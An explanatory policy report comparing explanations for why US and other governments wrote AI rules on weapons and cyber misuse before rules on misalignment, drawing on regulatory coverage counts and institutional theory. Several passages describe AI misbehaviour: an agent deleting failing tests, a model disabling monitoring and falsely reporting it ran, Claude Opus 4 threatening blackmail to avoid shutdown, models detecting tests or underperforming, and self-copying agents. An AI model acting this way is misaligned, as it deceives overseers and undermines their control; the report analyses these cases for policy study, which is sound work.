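# Why governments regulate AI misuse before AI misalignment: institutional inheritance and its rivals

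## Which AI risks governments have written rules for

AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders, agency rules and standards that governments apply to the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with familiar problems such as privacy, discrimination and software that fails when people rely on it. A smaller part deals with harm on a far larger scale. A person might misuse an AI system to design a weapon or break into a power company's network. An AI system might also act against the intentions of the people who built and run it, which is called misalignment. Several governments wrote rules about weapons and cyberattacks before they wrote any about misalignment, or attached firmer duties to the weapons and cyber rules. This report calls that pattern misuse-first regulation.

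### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a criminal might have a chatbot write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and then send it to a hospital. The chatbot does what the user asks, and the harm comes from the user's intent.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, to fix a program until it passes all its tests, and the agent might delete the tests that fail. Nobody asked for that or meant any harm. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system scores well on a measure of success without doing the job that the measure was meant to track.

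Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. For example, if an agent copied itself onto servers beyond its developer's reach, shutting down the original would leave the copies running. Misalignment does not always involve loss of control, since the programmer whose agent deleted the tests can still switch it off. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. If a criminal released a self-copying agent on purpose, the agent would be doing what its user wanted, even though nobody, including the criminal, could stop it.

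One event can be both misuse and misalignment. Suppose a thief sends an AI agent to steal files from one company, and the agent also breaks into the company's suppliers. The theft is misuse. The break-ins at the suppliers are misalignment because neither the thief nor the developer intended them, even though they would not have happened without the thief. An investigator would need a good record of the thief's instructions to separate the two. It is also easier to apply the law to the thief, whom a prosecutor can charge, than to the damage that no person chose.

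Researchers who catalogue AI risks commonly distinguish misuse from misalignment, but they define the categories differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes several earlier schemes. One has four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Another has only two, one combining accidents with malicious use and the other covering misaligned goals. The paper calls such categories "fairly subjective", and their subjectivity matters for anyone counting rules by the risk they address.

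The most relevant catalogue for such a count is the taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a web page that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Misuse falls under the domain "Malicious Actors", which has one subdomain for disinformation and surveillance, one for fraud and scams, and one for "cyberattacks, weapons development or use, and mass harm". Misalignment has a separate subdomain, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Another subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", spans both, covering systems with skills such as deception or hacking, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction.

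### The US bodies involved

Five US federal bodies recur in the history of these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced computer chips. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear warheads and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Its staff have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a chatbot's answer about a nuclear bomb is dangerous or merely wrong.

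The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps government offices and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems defend their networks. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws, but it can mostly only advise private companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), in the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

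The newest of the five bodies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in June 2025. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, largely under voluntary agreements with their developers. The other four had their legal powers, staff and budgets before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A body that has all three for a given risk is that risk's institutional home.

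### Counting what the documents cover

A joint project of the MIT group and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes it possible to check the misuse-first pattern with numbers. CSET's AGORA archive holds laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. In the project's pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), the team set out to label the archive with a large language model because reading it by hand would take far too long. CSET reports that they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. An April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), brought the total past 1,000 and added labels such as legislative status.

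The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 subdomains. A score of 1 means the document never mentions the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against it. A 3, which the project calls good coverage, means it describes measures with clear procedures, typically over a paragraph or more. The document must mention the risk itself, so one that only sets up a committee to oversee AI should not count as covering "governance failure" unless it also describes how such oversight might fail.

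Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found the widest coverage for security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. It found the least coverage for AI welfare and rights, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Neither misalignment nor weapons and cyber misuse appears in either group, so these extremes provide little evidence about whether governments regulate misuse before misalignment.

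*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a later paper by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), uses the project's scores for 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It reports how many documents mention each subdomain and how many of those give it good coverage. The table shows a selection of these results, with shares of the 684 calculated from the paper's counts.

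| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 (48.5%) | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 (39.0%) | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23.4%) | 62 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 |
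| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9.4%) | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1.3%) | 1 |

About three times as many federal documents mention weapons and cyber misuse as mention misalignment (112 against 38). Those that mention misalignment also less often attach a concrete measure to it. Of the 38, 10 (26%) reach good coverage, against 48 of the 112 (43%) for weapons and cyber misuse. The difference in these percentages rests on small numbers, and Hung and colleagues urge caution about depth scores for rarely mentioned risks. If the model had scored five more of the misalignment documents as good, their share would have risen to 39%.

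The paper's appendix also contains a misprint that swaps the description of cyberattacks and weapons with that of fraud. The error probably comes from an older numbering of the taxonomy, which puts the two subdomains in the opposite order and which MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, still lists. If only the descriptions were swapped, the figures above are right. If the counts were swapped too, weapons and cyber misuse has 160 mentions and 62 cases of good coverage, and its lead over misalignment grows to about four to one in mentions and six to one in good coverage. Weapons and cyber misuse leads in both cases, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

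### How far the pattern holds

The top row of the table, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers 332 documents about attacks on AI systems, such as a spy stealing a company's model or a hacker hiding instructions in a web page so that someone's AI assistant leaks private data. The use of an AI system to attack something else belongs in the weapons and cyber row. The top row's name is easy to mistake for cyber misuse, but adding its 332 documents to the misuse side would turn a gap of three to one into one of over ten to one, and most of that larger gap would be an artefact of the misclassification.

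With security set aside, weapons and cyber misuse is only the tenth most mentioned of the 24 subdomains. Federal documents mention unreliable software, competition between AI developers or between states, and privacy far more often, so the federal government is not preoccupied with AI-made weapons. The claim that governments regulate misuse first is only about its order relative to misalignment.

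Both rows are also looser than the terms they stand in for. The weapons and cyber row includes lethal autonomous weapons, so it could count a defence bill about the armed forces' own use of AI, which has little to do with criminals or terrorists. National security is the sector that the 684 documents mention most, in 415 of them, so the overlap could be considerable. Some of the 123 documents about dangerous capabilities presumably concern misaligned systems as well as malicious people, since testing whether a model can hack its way through a network is useful against either danger. Counting part of that row towards misalignment would narrow the gap, but the published totals don't show by how much. Loss of control has no row. The row for "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand decisions over to AI systems or come to feel powerless, rather than systems that their operators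 cannot stop.

The scores themselves also have weaknesses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk just because the text contains governance-related language. If such errors added the same number of false mentions to each row, the real gap would be wider than the scores show. Removing 20 from each, for example, would leave 92 documents against 18, a ratio of about five to one instead of three to one. But there is little reason to trust that the errors are even, because an older page of the project, the *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model misunderstood "governance failure" so badly that the topic's high rank means nothing. Six documents were also a small sample for choosing a model to classify a thousand, and the Initiative describes a systematic validation study as still under way.

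The archive is also skewed, since most of its documents come from the US federal government and many are proposals that never became law. Hung and colleagues state that they measure attention in documents. They weight every document equally, so a narrow bill that died in committee counts as much as a major executive order. Their totals also combine six years, so they can't be used to tell which risk came first. Evidence that misuse rules came earlier has to come from particular federal orders and their dates. The pattern is weaker outside the federal record, since the European Union and some US states have passed laws that name loss of control.

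However, AGORA also leaves out general laws that never mention AI. Several of those already cover misuse, so including them would probably increase misuse's lead in the count. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, for example, makes it a crime to break into a computer, whether the intruder wrote the code himself or had a chatbot write it. No comparable federal statute covers an AI agent that breaks in without anyone intending it to.

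### Three explanations

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which made the map, suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether legal and technical frameworks for it exist, or how directly the risk fits established regulatory concepts. Hung and colleagues similarly observe that risks matching existing regulatory categories, such as privacy, get more mentions and more operational detail, while coverage tends to be thin where no one is clearly responsible. Neither team set out to test these ideas, and environmental harm is at least one awkward case for them. It has had a federal agency since 1970, yet only 38 documents mention it, the same number as mention misalignment, and only two treat it in any depth. Existing environmental law may make AI-specific rules seem unnecessary, but this case is a reason not to assume that an agency's existence is enough to produce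 them.

There are three competing explanations for why governments regulate AI misuse before misalignment. The first, institutional inheritance, is that a new risk gets rules when it fits existing agencies and legal categories, as weapons and cyber misuse did but misalignment did not. The second is that policymakers demand proof of harm before they regulate, and misuse met this evidence standard sooner because it was easier to demonstrate. The third is that lobbying by the AI industry shaped which risks the rules cover and how heavily they bind the companies.

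## The argument that AI rules follow existing agencies and legal categories

Institutional inheritance has no single author. Political scientists worked out its general parts well before ChatGPT, in studies of missile crises, pension schemes and typewriter keyboards, and researchers on AI policy have since made remarks that point the same way. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. When a new problem appears, a government usually gives it to a body that already exists, because a new body needs legislation, money and time.
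2. That body acts on the part of the problem that falls under its statutes and that its staff already know how to handle.
3. Weapons and cyber misuse suit such bodies well, since governments have long had agencies that look for hostile people and control dangerous goods.
4. A misaligned AI system can do harm with no hostile person behind it and no controlled item changing hands. That suits none of these agencies, so rules on it come later or bind less.

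A good deal of research supports the first two steps, which are general claims about government. There is much less evidence for the last two, which are about AI.

### Why governments reuse the bodies they have

The argument starts from research into why institutions are hard to leave once they are built. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) brought the idea of increasing returns from economics into political science. In a process with increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

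Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds, and a second red raises it to three quarters. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw hardly changes the mix. The first few draws are mostly luck, but they have a large effect on the final proportions.

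Pierson adopts the economist Brian Arthur's view that four conditions produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through practice, benefits from coordinating with others, and people's wish to choose the option they expect others to choose. An agency that works on nuclear weapons plausibly meets all four. Its secure laboratories are expensive to build, and its staff learn from each case. Their work is more useful because police forces, intelligence agencies and allied governments organise theirs to match. A company that expects officials to ask about nuclear weapons will hire people who can answer, which makes it easier for officials to keep asking.

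A president who wants to know whether chatbots help bomb-makers can therefore ask the National Nuclear Security Administration now, or wait for Congress to create a new body. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has called for a central federal authority to monitor and regulate advanced general-purpose AI. It also wants independent auditors to be able to block the release of a dangerous system. Powers like these would need an act of Congress, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, thought a major AI bill was unlikely to pass in 2026.

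The urn model fits AI policy only loosely. It shows why people continue along a path, but the inheritance argument must also explain why an agency built for one problem would take on another. There is also a risk of seeing the pattern everywhere, since anyone determined to find an older agency behind a new AI rule will probably find one. Page (2006) observed in *Path Dependence* that the concept of path dependence had spread to almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns.

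An existing agency can also change a lot as it takes on new work. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four ways this happens. Layering adds new rules on top of old ones, as when a government attaches a voluntary private pension to a public scheme. Conversion keeps the rules but uses them for a new purpose. Displacement replaces the old rules. In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances have changed.

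Which of these happens depends, in their account, on how easily opponents can block reform and how much freedom officials have to interpret the rules. If opponents can easily block reform, the likely result is layering when officials have little freedom and drift when they have a lot. If opponents can't easily block it, the likely result is displacement when officials have little freedom and conversion when they have a lot.

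On this theory, Congress is unlikely to replace the existing agencies with a single AI regulator, because opponents have many chances to stop a bill. It would be easier to layer an AI testing duty on top of an existing agency's other work. Conversion is more likely inside the executive branch, where a president can redirect an office without a vote. The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI looks like conversion, since a new administration kept the body and changed its stated purpose. Drift may matter most for misalignment. If computer-crime law stays the same while AI agents start breaking into networks that nobody told them to attack, the law will cover a smaller share of break-ins.

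Conversion can also strengthen a weak body. Congress gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission very little power in 1964, but Mahoney and Thelen recount how its officials worked with civil rights groups and the courts to turn a weak rule into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. CAISI's lack of legal power in 2026 therefore doesn't determine what it will be able to do in ten years.

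AI law has taken similar routes internationally. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes three. States can reinterpret an old rule, such as by applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. They can add to an old rule, as they did in 2015 when they amended the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to deal with self-driving vehicles. They can also write a new framework, such as the EU's AI Act. The first route resembles conversion, and the second resembles layering. The paper proposes these categories as a guide for later research and doesn't establish which route is most common.

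### Why an agency acts on only part of a problem

The second step comes from Graham Allison's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, published as an article in 1969 and as the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. One of his three models treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations, each with its own share of the country's problems and its own standard procedures. Leaders can choose among the things these organisations have trained and equipped people to do, but can rarely get much else at short notice.

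Allison uses Pearl Harbor as an example. By 7 December 1941, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, a report of an unusual change in Japanese codes and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. The Navy still did almost exactly what it had done the day before. Allison argues that the fleet was following its routines and that none of the warnings triggered a different one. He also argues that an organisation with an unfamiliar problem first looks for solutions close to what it already does. An agency that tracks weapons will therefore tend to ask about weapons when it examines a new AI model.

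Allison presented these claims as tendencies with exceptions. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The inheritance argument uses only the part of Allison's theory about routines, but that part is too loose to predict any single decision.

There is also direct evidence against a strong version of the argument. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) traces how the US government has tried to control the private companies that develop technology for autonomous weapons. If institutional history determined the government's approach, it should have settled on one, at least for a while. Instead, the government moved from building technology together with companies to light regulation, then to attempts at building it inside the state,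 and then to strict regulation. Johansen and Kruck attribute these shifts to the speed of technological change and the intensity of great-power competition.

Some of the agencies, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958, lasted even as the methods changed. So inheritance may be a better predictor of which agency handles a problem than of how the agency handles it.

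### What the agencies inherit

Legal authority is the most obvious thing an agency inherits. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to go back to Congress each time it wants to restrict an export. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) shows that existing export rules already cover some of the chips companies use to train AI. They can also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up a quarter or more of it. US export law applies to information as well as hardware, so some of the military data a company might train a model on could already be on a munitions list.

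Staff and buildings matter too. To test whether a chatbot can help someone make a nuclear weapon, an agency needs a room approved for classified work and a scientist cleared to discuss the right answer. The weapons agencies had both long before they took an interest in chatbots. No older agency had a comparable group of specialists in AI systems that deceive people. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the much newer CAISI as having the government's deepest AI expertise, which most other agencies sorely lack.

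Agencies also inherit threat models, which describe who might attack, what they want and what they could bring. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, describes the armed attackers that a power plant's guards must be able to resist. An analyst could add a chatbot to the attackers' equipment without changing the rest of the description. It is harder to add a misaligned AI system that the plant's owner bought and installed. The closest existing entry is probably the insider, an employee who turns against the plant, but an insider has a background to check and usually a motive.

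Finally, agencies inherit legal categories, and most of the relevant ones assume a culprit or a controlled item. A prosecutor has to show who committed a crime and, for most serious crimes, what they intended. An export official has to know what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. If a misaligned agent wipes a company's records on the company's own computers, a prosecutor has nobody to charge, and export controls don't apply because nothing was exported.

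Military targeting, like environmental harm, has drawn little attention in AI policy despite having an institutional home, in this case an enormous one in the Defense Department. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate about AI and national security fixed on CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, including hypothetical bioweapons, and neglected the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and choosing targets. One possible reason is that the department wants these systems for itself. The third step therefore needs the qualification that the agency's job must be to restrain other people. An agency that is also the main customer for a technology may be slow to write rules against it.

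### Two test results

Suppose CAISI tests a new model before its release, under a voluntary agreement with the developer, and gets two bad results in the same week. In one test, the model helps a tester past a difficult step in designing a nuclear weapon. In the other, a tester gives the model a task and tells it to leave a monitoring program running. The model switches the program off, finishes the task and reports that the program ran the whole time.

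CAISI would take the weapon result to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear weapon design information secret, and the government has long read it as covering such information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Officials could therefore classify the transcript at once. The Act also lets the Justice Department ask a court to stop a disclosure, as it did in 1979 to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. A judge agreed, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security could consider whether the developer needs a licence to send the model abroad, and the FBI could look for anyone who had asked the model the same questions.

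Congress did not have chatbots in mind when it created these powers. A court might refuse to treat a model as a secret document, and it is unclear whether officials could make an American company withdraw the model in the United States. But officials would know whom to call, and several of those people could start work that day.

The deception result would probably stay with CAISI. It has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the nuclear agency has no reason to take it. Nobody at the company wanted the monitoring to stop, so the FBI has no suspect, and the export officials have no foreign buyer to investigate. CAISI can tell the developer, suggest changes, test the model again and warn other parts of the government, but it has no legal power to order a fix or block the model's release.

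Two other agencies might act if the result were described differently. CISA could treat a model that disables monitoring as a security flaw and order civilian federal agencies to deal with it on their own systems, but the order would not bind the developer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue the developer for false advertising if it had advertised the model as always following instructions, but the model's behaviour would only be evidence of the false advertising.

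Both results reach the government through the same voluntary agreement, so it learns of them equally early. But the number of officials with the power and knowledge to respond is different for each result.

People who work in national security describe a similar gap. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, of whom 87% had worked or still worked for the US government. By their account, respondents were clear that no institutional mechanism exists to act on a warning sign of loss of control.

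The same respondents put misuse first among the threats from advanced AI, with 72% placing misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. But their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was still 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The survey is limited evidence for inheritance. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a new regulator, supported the survey. Its respondents work in security, so they may rank misuse first because their jobs have trained them to see it, which would fit the second step of the argument. But they may also rank it first because they know the subject well and are right about the danger, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

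### How close published work comes to the argument

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's remark about established regulatory concepts is the closest published statement of the argument's claim about legal categories, but it does not cover agencies, staff or budgets.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins come closer to the inheritance argument when they discuss agencies. In July 2026, they warned that the intelligence agencies or the military could become an "easy fallback" if civilian agencies lacked the capacity to deal with AI. In their view, the security agencies know their own fields but lean towards secrecy and central control, and have traditionally played little part in regulating domestic business. This warning is about future crises, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

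The main example is Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. In early June the White House issued an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

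The episode shows that the US government can act quickly and firmly on a cyber risk, but it is weaker evidence that inherited agencies were the reason. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe an improvised process with contested legal authority, and they suggest that Anthropic's poor relations with the government may have mattered as much as safety standards. They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to learn about, while anything developers hide goes unregulated. Because that problem comes from missing information, it would remain even if every risk had an agency responsible for it.

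Britain offers a partial parallel. According to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper house, the UK has no AI-specific legislation and regulates AI under existing legal frameworks wherever it is used. Current and previous governments have both acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI without passing a statute on it, but Britain has no AI statute on weapons or cyber misuse either. Its record shows a government relying on older law, but doesn't clearly show which of the two risks it addressed first.

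Relying on existing agencies may sometimes be the right choice. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined four popular proposals for AI rules (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* and found that all of them raise the question of who in government should coordinate and enforce them. They also argue that reform outside AI law can sometimes address a harm better. For instance, controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials may prevent bioweapons more effectively than controlling language models.

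Guha and colleagues mention that governments may also focus on weapons because they are inclined to regulate what the psychologist Paul Slovic called dread risks, dangers that feel uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Dread may well have helped put bioweapons on the agenda, but it doesn't explain why misalignment came later, because an AI system that nobody can stop fits Slovic's description at least as well.

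### The objection from accident regulators

The fourth step, as worded above, is too strong, because the United States has several large agencies that deal with unintended harm and can act without first finding a culprit. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a dangerous defect.

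The best reply is that Congress gave each of these agencies authority over a kind of product. If misaligned software made a car ignore its driver, the highway agency could order a recall, and the FDA could step in if a medical device had a similar fault. But a general-purpose agent that deletes a company's backups is not a vehicle, a drug or a reactor, so it falls outside their authority. The fourth step should therefore be narrowed to the claim that no agency has authority over misalignment in a general-purpose system outside any regulated product. The narrower claim still covers most of what frontier developers sell.

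Accident regulators also depend on tests that engineers accept. An aircraft inspector, for example, can check whether a wing bears a specified load. No comparable test can show that a model will never deceive its operator, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Guha and colleagues list the lack of technical consensus on standards among the common obstacles to AI regulation. If Congress gave the job to an accident regulator, the agency would therefore have to invent much of the method.

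Officials can still borrow a regulator's method without involving the regulator. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for FDA-style oversight of AI, in which developers would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fear of cyber risk prompted the proposal. Hassett's proposal would apply an accident regulator's method to a misuse risk, which is unexpected under a simple division where security agencies handle misuse and accident agencies handle everything else.

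The history of these regulators is a more serious problem for the argument. Congress did create agencies and rules for harms that nobody intended, often after people died. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency two years later. The lack of a suitable agency or law can therefore be temporary. If misalignment rules are delayed mainly because no such disaster has happened, then the lack of proven harm explains more of the delay than institutional inheritance does. Governments also inherit different laws, and the European Union can build AI rules on a strong tradition of product-safety law.

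### Four predictions

Almost any AI rule has some precedent, so the inheritance argument is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and it makes at least four.

1. The first AI risks to get firm rules should be those for which an agency already has the authority, staff and budget, along with the job of restraining other people. In the United States that means weapons and cyber misuse before misalignment. The prediction would fail if firm duties on misalignment came first, or if the rules on weapons came mainly from bodies with no background in weapons.

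2. Agencies should copy the instruments they already use, such as export licences, classified testing and reports on anything above a set threshold. As Khlaaf and colleagues describe, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Export officials had earlier controlled supercomputers by their speed, so the form was familiar. This is probably the weakest of the four predictions, given how often the US government changed its methods for controlling military AI.

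3. Misalignment should enter law only when someone restates it in familiar terms, for example as a security flaw, a defective product or an incident that companies must report. Some researchers already describe loss of control in this way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates minor cases from more serious ones with a threshold of economic damage that the Department of Homeland Security already uses for national-level events. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adopt the phrase "indications and warning", the intelligence agencies' term for watching for signs of an attack. These are proposals, however, and no legislature has to follow them. The prediction would fail if a law let a regulator act against a model simply because it pursued aims that its developer did not intend, with no need to show a security breach, a defect or damage.

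4. The first risk that the rules cover should differ with the agency in charge. A nuclear agency should begin with nuclear weapons, and a consumer protection agency with false claims about products. Early international work looks consistent with this. Tallberg and colleagues note that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted recommendations on AI ethics in 2021, while the Council of Europe, which is best known for its human rights convention, was preparing a treaty on AI. This prediction does the most to separate inheritance from its rivals, because agencies within one government can draw on much the same evidence and hear from the same companies. If they all began with the same risk regardless of their missions, inheritance would be the wrong explanation.

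## The argument that misuse was regulated first because it was easier to prove

The evidence-standard explanation is simpler than institutional inheritance. If officials wait for proof, the rules mostly follow the order in which the evidence arrived, and the existing agencies matter much less.

Cyberattacks fit this explanation best. Criminals were locking up hospital computers long before ChatGPT, so officials already knew that people would attempt such attacks and what damage they did. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes cyberattacks as common and fairly predictable, with a clear path from what a model can do to how someone might misuse it. A tester can also have a model attack a copy of a real network and record whether it breaks in.

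Weapons are harder to test, but governments employ people who know how they work. A chemist who has spent years studying nerve agents can read instructions written by a model and judge whether they would produce one. Past attacks, though they did not involve AI, also show that some people would try to use such weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. When officials wrote the first rules on frontier models, nobody could point to a comparable disaster in which a misaligned AI system had killed people.

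### Marginal risk

Misuse also has a natural baseline, which is the harm people can already do with existing tools such as internet search. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers measure marginal risk, the harm an AI system adds beyond that baseline, in areas ranging from scams to biosecurity.

Suppose 1,000 untrained people each attempt one step in making a toxin. With internet search alone, 20 succeed. With search and a chatbot, 30 succeed. About 20 of those 30 would have succeeded without the chatbot, so its marginal risk is 10 successes per 1,000 people, or one percentage point.

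Ten extra successes can still be a small change or a large one, depending on how many people could already manage the step with a search engine. A rise from 500 people to 510 would hardly matter, but a rise from 1 to 11 would be an elevenfold increase. A regulator therefore has to look at the ratio as well as the difference, and then decide how much of an increase is too much.

It is less clear what to compare a misaligned system with. One option is a human contractor who does the same job as an AI agent. If contractors deleted files without permission in 2 of every 10,000 jobs and agents did so in 12, the agents' marginal risk would be 10 per 10,000. This comparison works for everyday mishaps but not for the most serious kinds of loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself onto thousands of servers. Human contractors can't do that, so there is no human rate to subtract.

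### Why misalignment tests are harder to read

In a weapons test, the model's answer is itself the danger. If a model gives a tester correct instructions, it could give them to a customer too. In a misalignment test, by contrast, researchers want to know how the model will behave elsewhere, usually with more freedom and without close supervision.

That prediction is unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. Repeating the test many times doesn't help much, because the model may detect it each time.

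Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for an invented company. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. It made the threat much more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in actual use.

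Someone worried about misalignment can point out that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and that real companies' inboxes contain secrets too. A sceptic can reply that the researchers wrote a story in which blackmail was the obvious next event, and the model continued it. More runs of the same experiment wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the scenario resembles anything the model will meet in its work.

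Standard benchmarks have a different weakness. Many of the tests developers use to measure how harmless a model is track its general ability instead, according to a study cited in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). A model could therefore get a better safety score just by becoming more capable.

Developers also hold much of the evidence from real use. A hospital that loses its files to ransomware will usually notice and call for help, whereas an odd decision by an AI agent may leave a trace only in a company's logs. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so outside researchers learned little from one of the first public cases of a chatbot going badly wrong.

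Misuse is easier to prove than misalignment, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A model could deliberately do badly on a weapons test, which would mislead the chemist too. A correct answer about a weapon is also only one step towards obtaining one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect.

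### How much proof to require

The explanation also depends on how much proof officials want before they act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people cite in public comments on federal AI policy, describes how two administrations with very different views of regulation both directed agencies to base decisions on evidence. This direction leaves open what counts as credible evidence and who should supply it, questions that the study calls a recurring point of contention in US policymaking.

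Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence for what they call "highly committal policy". They don't define the phrase, but they worry that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks it is meant to address. In the meantime, they want more research, more openness from developers and better monitoring of harm after release. They also propose a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about the future could still agree on what to do if a particular danger appeared. This approach could also apply to misalignment, and they include "unintended behaviors" among the things that laboratory tests should look for.

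Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sets a stricter condition for new regulation. In a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he argues that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks. In his view, discussion of those risks still consists largely of research questions and hypotheticals. a16z invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in how they are regulated.

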